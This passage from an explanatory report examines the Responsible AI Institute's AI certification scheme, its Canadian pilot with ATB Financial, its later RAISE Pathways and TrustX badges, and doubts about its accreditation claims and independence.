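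A company that disagreed with its certification result first complained to the auditing firm, which had 120 days to decide. If the firm missed the deadline, the company won automatically. The Institute made the final decision on unresolved disputes. The procedure covered only companies unhappy with their own results, so a rejected job applicant could not use it to challenge a certificate. A certificate could be suspended if a government regulator clearly linked the system to illegal or harmful activity, or if the system failed its yearly reassessment. The same auditing firm would normally carry out that reassessment.

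The Institute's Working Council approved changes to the scheme every six months. In the white paper the Institute called the council an "arm's length internal approval body", but according to the guidebook its members included the Institute's executive director, alongside 10 to 15 people from industry, academia and civil society. Before a new question reached the council, the Institute would test it on a company's AI system and ask the company's opinion. If the response was negative, the Institute would rework or drop the question. This could remove unworkable questions, but it also gave companies a chance to resist demanding ones.

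The Institute would decide what to change by comparing its questions with new regulations, academic and government reports, and developments in AI policy. The guidebook did not specifically list new or revised standards among these sources, although ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF were both still drafts and the Institute had promised to incorporate NIST's work as it developed.

A certified company could display the Institute's logo on its website, along with a description of the certified system and a disclaimer that the logo did not cover the company's other AI systems. The guidebook did not require a disclaimer about endorsement by ISO, IEEE or NIST.

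## The Canadian pilot and the badges that followed

The certification scheme had its most public test in Canada. In its press release *RAI Institute and Standards Council of Canada Launch First AI Certification Pilot* (26 May 2022), the Responsible AI Institute said the Standards Council of Canada would lead a project to work out how to assess AI management systems. The Council wanted to be ready to accredit certifiers soon after the ISO/IEC 42001 standard came out, so it tried the draft on a real company.

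The Institute's own scheme was an addition to this plan. In its release, on the Responsible AI Institute's page *SCC Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Management Systems*, the Council named Ernst & Young as the first certifier to take part. It said it would also draw on the "added value" of the schemes the Institute was developing.

### Two assessments at ATB Financial

The company was ATB Financial, an Alberta financial institution and a member of the Institute. It went through two separate assessments, which the Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) describes.

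Ernst & Young assessed how ATB managed AI across the organisation. ATB first completed the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores an algorithm's risks and what its owner has done to reduce them. Ernst & Young then turned the draft ISO standard into specific controls and compared them with ATB's existing practice. When ATB repeated the questionnaire at the end, its score for reducing risk had gone up. The Council saw a "potential link" between certification and better handling of AI risks. This evidence is thin because it comes from one company with no comparison group, and it concerns ISO/IEC 42001 rather than the Institute's scheme.

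The Institute assessed a single AI system called Next Best Conversation, which suggests to ATB's staff what they might discuss with a customer. ATB chose it because it affected customers directly and could raise ethical problems. The Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI* describes three steps:

1. Calibration. The Institute adapted its scheme to the system, using ATB's documents. It surveyed the field, looked for possible harms, checked its findings with experts and selected the controls.
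2. Evidence review. ATB answered the Institute's questions and supplied documents, and the Institute's staff asked for more where they needed it. FAIRLY AI, a company that sells AI compliance software, helped to test controls that called for extra expertise.
3. Scoring. After a final deadline for documents, the Institute's staff scored ATB's answers and evidence.

The system received a provisional certification. In its account, the Institute did not give the score or level, or explain what was provisional about the result.

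Calibration probably affected that result. According to the Council's report, some requirements did not apply to a recommender, and the required scores varied with risk. ATB's system counted as "low-risk, low agency". Adjusting the scores is reasonable for a tool that only prompts employees, but an outsider who doesn't know the adjusted scores can't tell how demanding the test was.

### What changed between the plan and the pilot

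In *RAI Institute Launches First-of-Its-Kind AI Certification Pilot*, a 2022 blog post, the Institute set out a five-step certification process. The Institute would identify harms, configure the assessment and document it. An accredited outside auditor would then carry out the audit and give the client the result. In spring 2023 Cybersecurity Law Report wrote that Ernst & Young was using the Institute's assessment on ATB's automated lending. The final accounts differ on almost every point:

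| | Plan or earlier report | Final accounts |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Automated lending | A recommender for staff |
| Who applied the Institute's scheme | An accredited auditor, reportedly Ernst & Young | The Institute, with help from FAIRLY AI |
| Ernst & Young's job | Assess the lending system | Assess ATB's management system |
| Result | Certification | Provisional certification |

The article may have confused the two halves of the pilot, because the Standards Council of Canada's release had already assigned the management system to Ernst & Young, or the plan may have changed. Either way, the Council said the Institute "had a testing and evaluation partner but not a formal auditor", and suggested using trained assessors next time.

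The Institute described the pilot as "real-world validation" of its scheme. The pilot showed that a company could answer the questions and find the documents. It also exposed some poor questions, and the Institute removed or changed about five of roughly 100.

The pilot could not show whether a different assessor would have given ATB the same score, which matters because several firms are supposed to award the certification. The organisation that wrote the questions also interpreted the answers, so the pilot did not test whether the written rules were clear enough for an auditor relying on them alone. The Council did examine whether certifiers found the draft ISO standard clear enough to apply repeatedly, but for the Institute's scheme it aimed only to gather lessons and fine-tune the questions.

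The choice of company also limited the pilot. The Institute called ATB "an ideal candidate" because its responsible AI practice was already mature, and the Institute had helped ATB build that practice. The Institute could not coach ATB or FAIRLY AI during the pilot, which helped keep the roles separate. But the pilot did not include a system that the assessors expected to fail, so it does not show whether the scheme would catch one. A pass for a tool that suggests conversation topics is also little evidence of how the scheme would work for lending, where someone can be denied a mortgage by mistake.

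The Council's report better supports the Institute's decision to certify systems as well as advise organisations. The Council compared AI to medical devices, for which assurance depends on both the manufacturer's management and the device itself. It also noted that international standards for assessing AI systems were lacking. In practice the organisational and system levels overlapped. The scheme had a part on organisational maturity, and ATB found that it could be hard to tell the requirements for the organisation from those for the system.

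### Access to SC 42 through Canada

The pilot also gave the Institute a connection to SC 42 that doesn't appear in the committee's liaison lists. To read the draft of ISO/IEC 42001, participants had to join the Canadian committee that follows SC 42's work, and the Council passed on their feedback through that committee. An OECD biography, *Benjamin Faveri*, adds that Faveri, an Institute analyst who worked on the pilot, contributed to standards development at ISO and IEEE. This may be why the Institute's *Frequently asked questions* page lists SC 42 among its affiliations.

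The Institute therefore had some access to the drafting of ISO/IEC 42001, although a place on a national committee is not a seat in SC 42. It is harder to find anything it contributed. The Standards Council of Canada describes comments on the draft only from Ernst & Young and ATB. Ernst & Young found words such as "organization" and "bias" unclear, but the published standard did not incorporate that feedback. The Council's section on lessons from the Institute is about the Institute's own scheme.

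### No public sign of approval

Faveri's biography says that the Institute had "recently submitted" its certification programme to the Council for accreditation. Cybersecurity Law Report said the Council was likely to approve the scheme by summer 2023.

There is no public sign that it did. In September 2024, more than a year later, the Standards Council of Canada still called the scheme a draft and mentioned neither an approval nor ATB's provisional certification. The Council planned to build a full accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001 but announced nothing similar for certifiers using the Institute's scheme.

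*Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reported that MHM Advisory was the first certifier the Council accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. The accreditation that came out of the pilot therefore covers certifying management systems, which the Institute had chosen not to do.

The claims about ANSI and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) are weaker still. In its 2022 blog post, the Responsible AI Institute said that it had based its scheme partly on "a harmonized review" with the two bodies. But *The Responsible AI Certification Program*, the Institute's white paper of June 2022, described the review as still to come. The launch release had promised only that the pilot's results would go to ANSI and UKAS, among others. Neither body appears to have published a review or an approval, so the blog post probably presented a plan as something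 already done.

The Institute nevertheless advertised "independent and accredited AI Conformity Assessments" on its questions page, which it updated around the end of 2023. Nothing in the Council's report supports the word "accredited". On the same page, the Institute rated a document review by an unaccredited second party as "medium-trust" and an audit by an accredited third party, the only route to certification, as "high-trust". ATB's assessment was closer to a medium-trust review, yet the Institute called the result a provisional certification.

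US agencies also took an interest in the scheme. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, asked for public comments on how to hold AI developers and users accountable. Cybersecurity Law Report noted that the request cited the Institute's certification several times. The citations show that the agency knew of the scheme and thought it relevant, but they were not an endorsement, because NTIA (2023) was collecting views for a policy report, not assessing certifications. That September, Var Shankar presented the certification to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (*Presentation to Nuclear Regulatory Commission*), which is also evidence only of interest.

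### RAISE Pathways and the 70% threshold

The Institute had said that it would test the certification scheme further after the pilot. In February 2025 it launched a different product, RAISE Pathways, which leads to badges. It promised that these would provide "tangible proof of compliance and leadership" (Responsible AI Institute, 2025). The Institute now describes itself more cautiously on its home page, as "not a compliance auditor".

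A company first rates its own governance on a platform that the Responsible AI Institute's *RAISE Pathways* page calls "self-guided". The platform has more than 1,100 controls, which the Institute has mapped to the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and other documents. The company earns a badge once it reaches a "70% implementation threshold", and the Institute then lists it in a public registry.

In April 2025 the Responsible AI Institute (2025) said the controls drew on 17 "global standards and guidelines". On its home page, it now calls them "17 recognized global standards". The earlier wording was more accurate, since the sources include a law (the EU AI Act) and voluntary guidance (the AI RMF).

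The threshold also means that a badge mapped to ISO/IEC 42001 does not show that its holder conforms to the standard. An accredited certifier would not certify a company that met only 70% of the requirements, and would expect it to deal with the rest. A badge holder may have done a lot of useful work based on the standard, but a buyer who needs to know whether a supplier conforms to it should ask for the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

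Blackbaud, which sells software to charities and schools, has earned two badges. Nunes explains in *Blackbaud Reinforces Its Responsible AI Approach With Independent Certifications* that one covers the company's generative AI and the other covers its machine learning models and data practices. The second badge uses 74 controls from an IEEE standard, Google's responsible AI practices, the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. If each control counts equally, a company needs 52 of the 74 to earn it. The 2022 scheme also set a minimum for each area, but the Institute doesn't mention one on its page about the current programme.

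Nunes, a manager at Blackbaud, calls the badges "independent certifications" and the first in "a series of accreditations". Neither term fits, and the Institute states on its home page, "We issue badges, not certifications." But Blackbaud had good reason to be confused, because the Institute describes RAISE Pathways on its *Verification Badges* page as a "certification program" with four "certification levels", and says that it can revoke a certification.

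### TrustX and the new laboratory

RAISE Pathways mainly covers a company's governance, while TrustX covers particular AI agents and systems. The Responsible AI Institute makes its boldest claims for TrustX. Its *From AI Ambition to AI Assurance* page says of the badge, "Your regulator recognizes it," without naming a regulator. The page also lists six "regulatory frameworks" that "now require documented AI governance", among them the AI RMF and ISO 42001. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

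This marketing repeatedly mentions NIST, but in connection with the AI RMF. The Institute's pages on RAISE Pathways, the badges and TrustX don't mention the NIST consortium, so the Institute is not using its membership to sell badges.

The offers differ in who does the checking:

| Offer | What it covers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Pathways badge | Governance of a company's AI | The company rates itself, then the Institute verifies |
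| TrustX badge | An AI agent or system | The Institute |
| TrustX through a licensed partner | A client's AI agents | The partner applies the method and the Institute confirms the result |
| TrustX Assurance Lab | How an agent behaves in tests | The Institute's laboratory |

The laboratory, which the Responsible AI Institute launched on 10 November 2026, could be the most valuable of these. It tests whether AI agents stay within set limits and produces evidence a company can use when deciding whether to deploy them. None of the published questions in the 2022 scheme required an auditor to run the system, so testing an agent's behaviour would fill a gap. The Institute calls the laboratory "independent" and "vendor-neutral". Those claims would be easier to accept if the laboratory were accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories.

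### The dispute over independence

The Institute bases its claim to independence on being a non-profit that doesn't sell AI. On its *Practical support for responsible AI governance* page, it contrasts itself with "vendors and consultants with something to sell" and says that it has "no commercial stake in your AI systems". The claim has some merit, because a software company that assesses its own product wants to sell it, and a consultancy can profit from finding problems that it is then paid to fix. The Institute has neither incentive to the same degree.

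The Institute does have a financial stake in its members, however. It has described membership fees as its main source of funding, and only members can earn its badges. A member that fails to earn one may not renew. Accredited certifiers also depend on fees from the companies they certify, but no accreditation body is known to oversee how the Institute handles this conflict. The Institute also writes the controls and advises members on how to meet them.

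The Institute's ties to the companies it assesses can be close. Blackbaud (2026) announced in February that it had won the Institute's award for outstanding organisation in responsible AI. Blackbaud also convened a coalition on AI for charities, and the Institute is a founding member. Employees of NatWest and U.S. Bank chair parts of the TrustX programme, according to the Responsible AI Institute. Their knowledge of banking is useful. There is no evidence that any of these ties influenced a badge, but a customer would still want an outside body to have examined the ties.

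Researchers have raised the same problem for AI assessment in general. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, argues in *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* that outside assessors can offer impartiality and expertise that a company lacks. The Institute has worked on AI governance for about a decade, which gives it a good claim to expertise, but its impartiality is harder for outsiders to establish.

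Even an independent assessment would be inadequate if it covered the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The Institute's badges could have a similar weakness. A company can deserve its badge for documenting its oversight and training its staff while its hiring tool still rejects qualified applicants.
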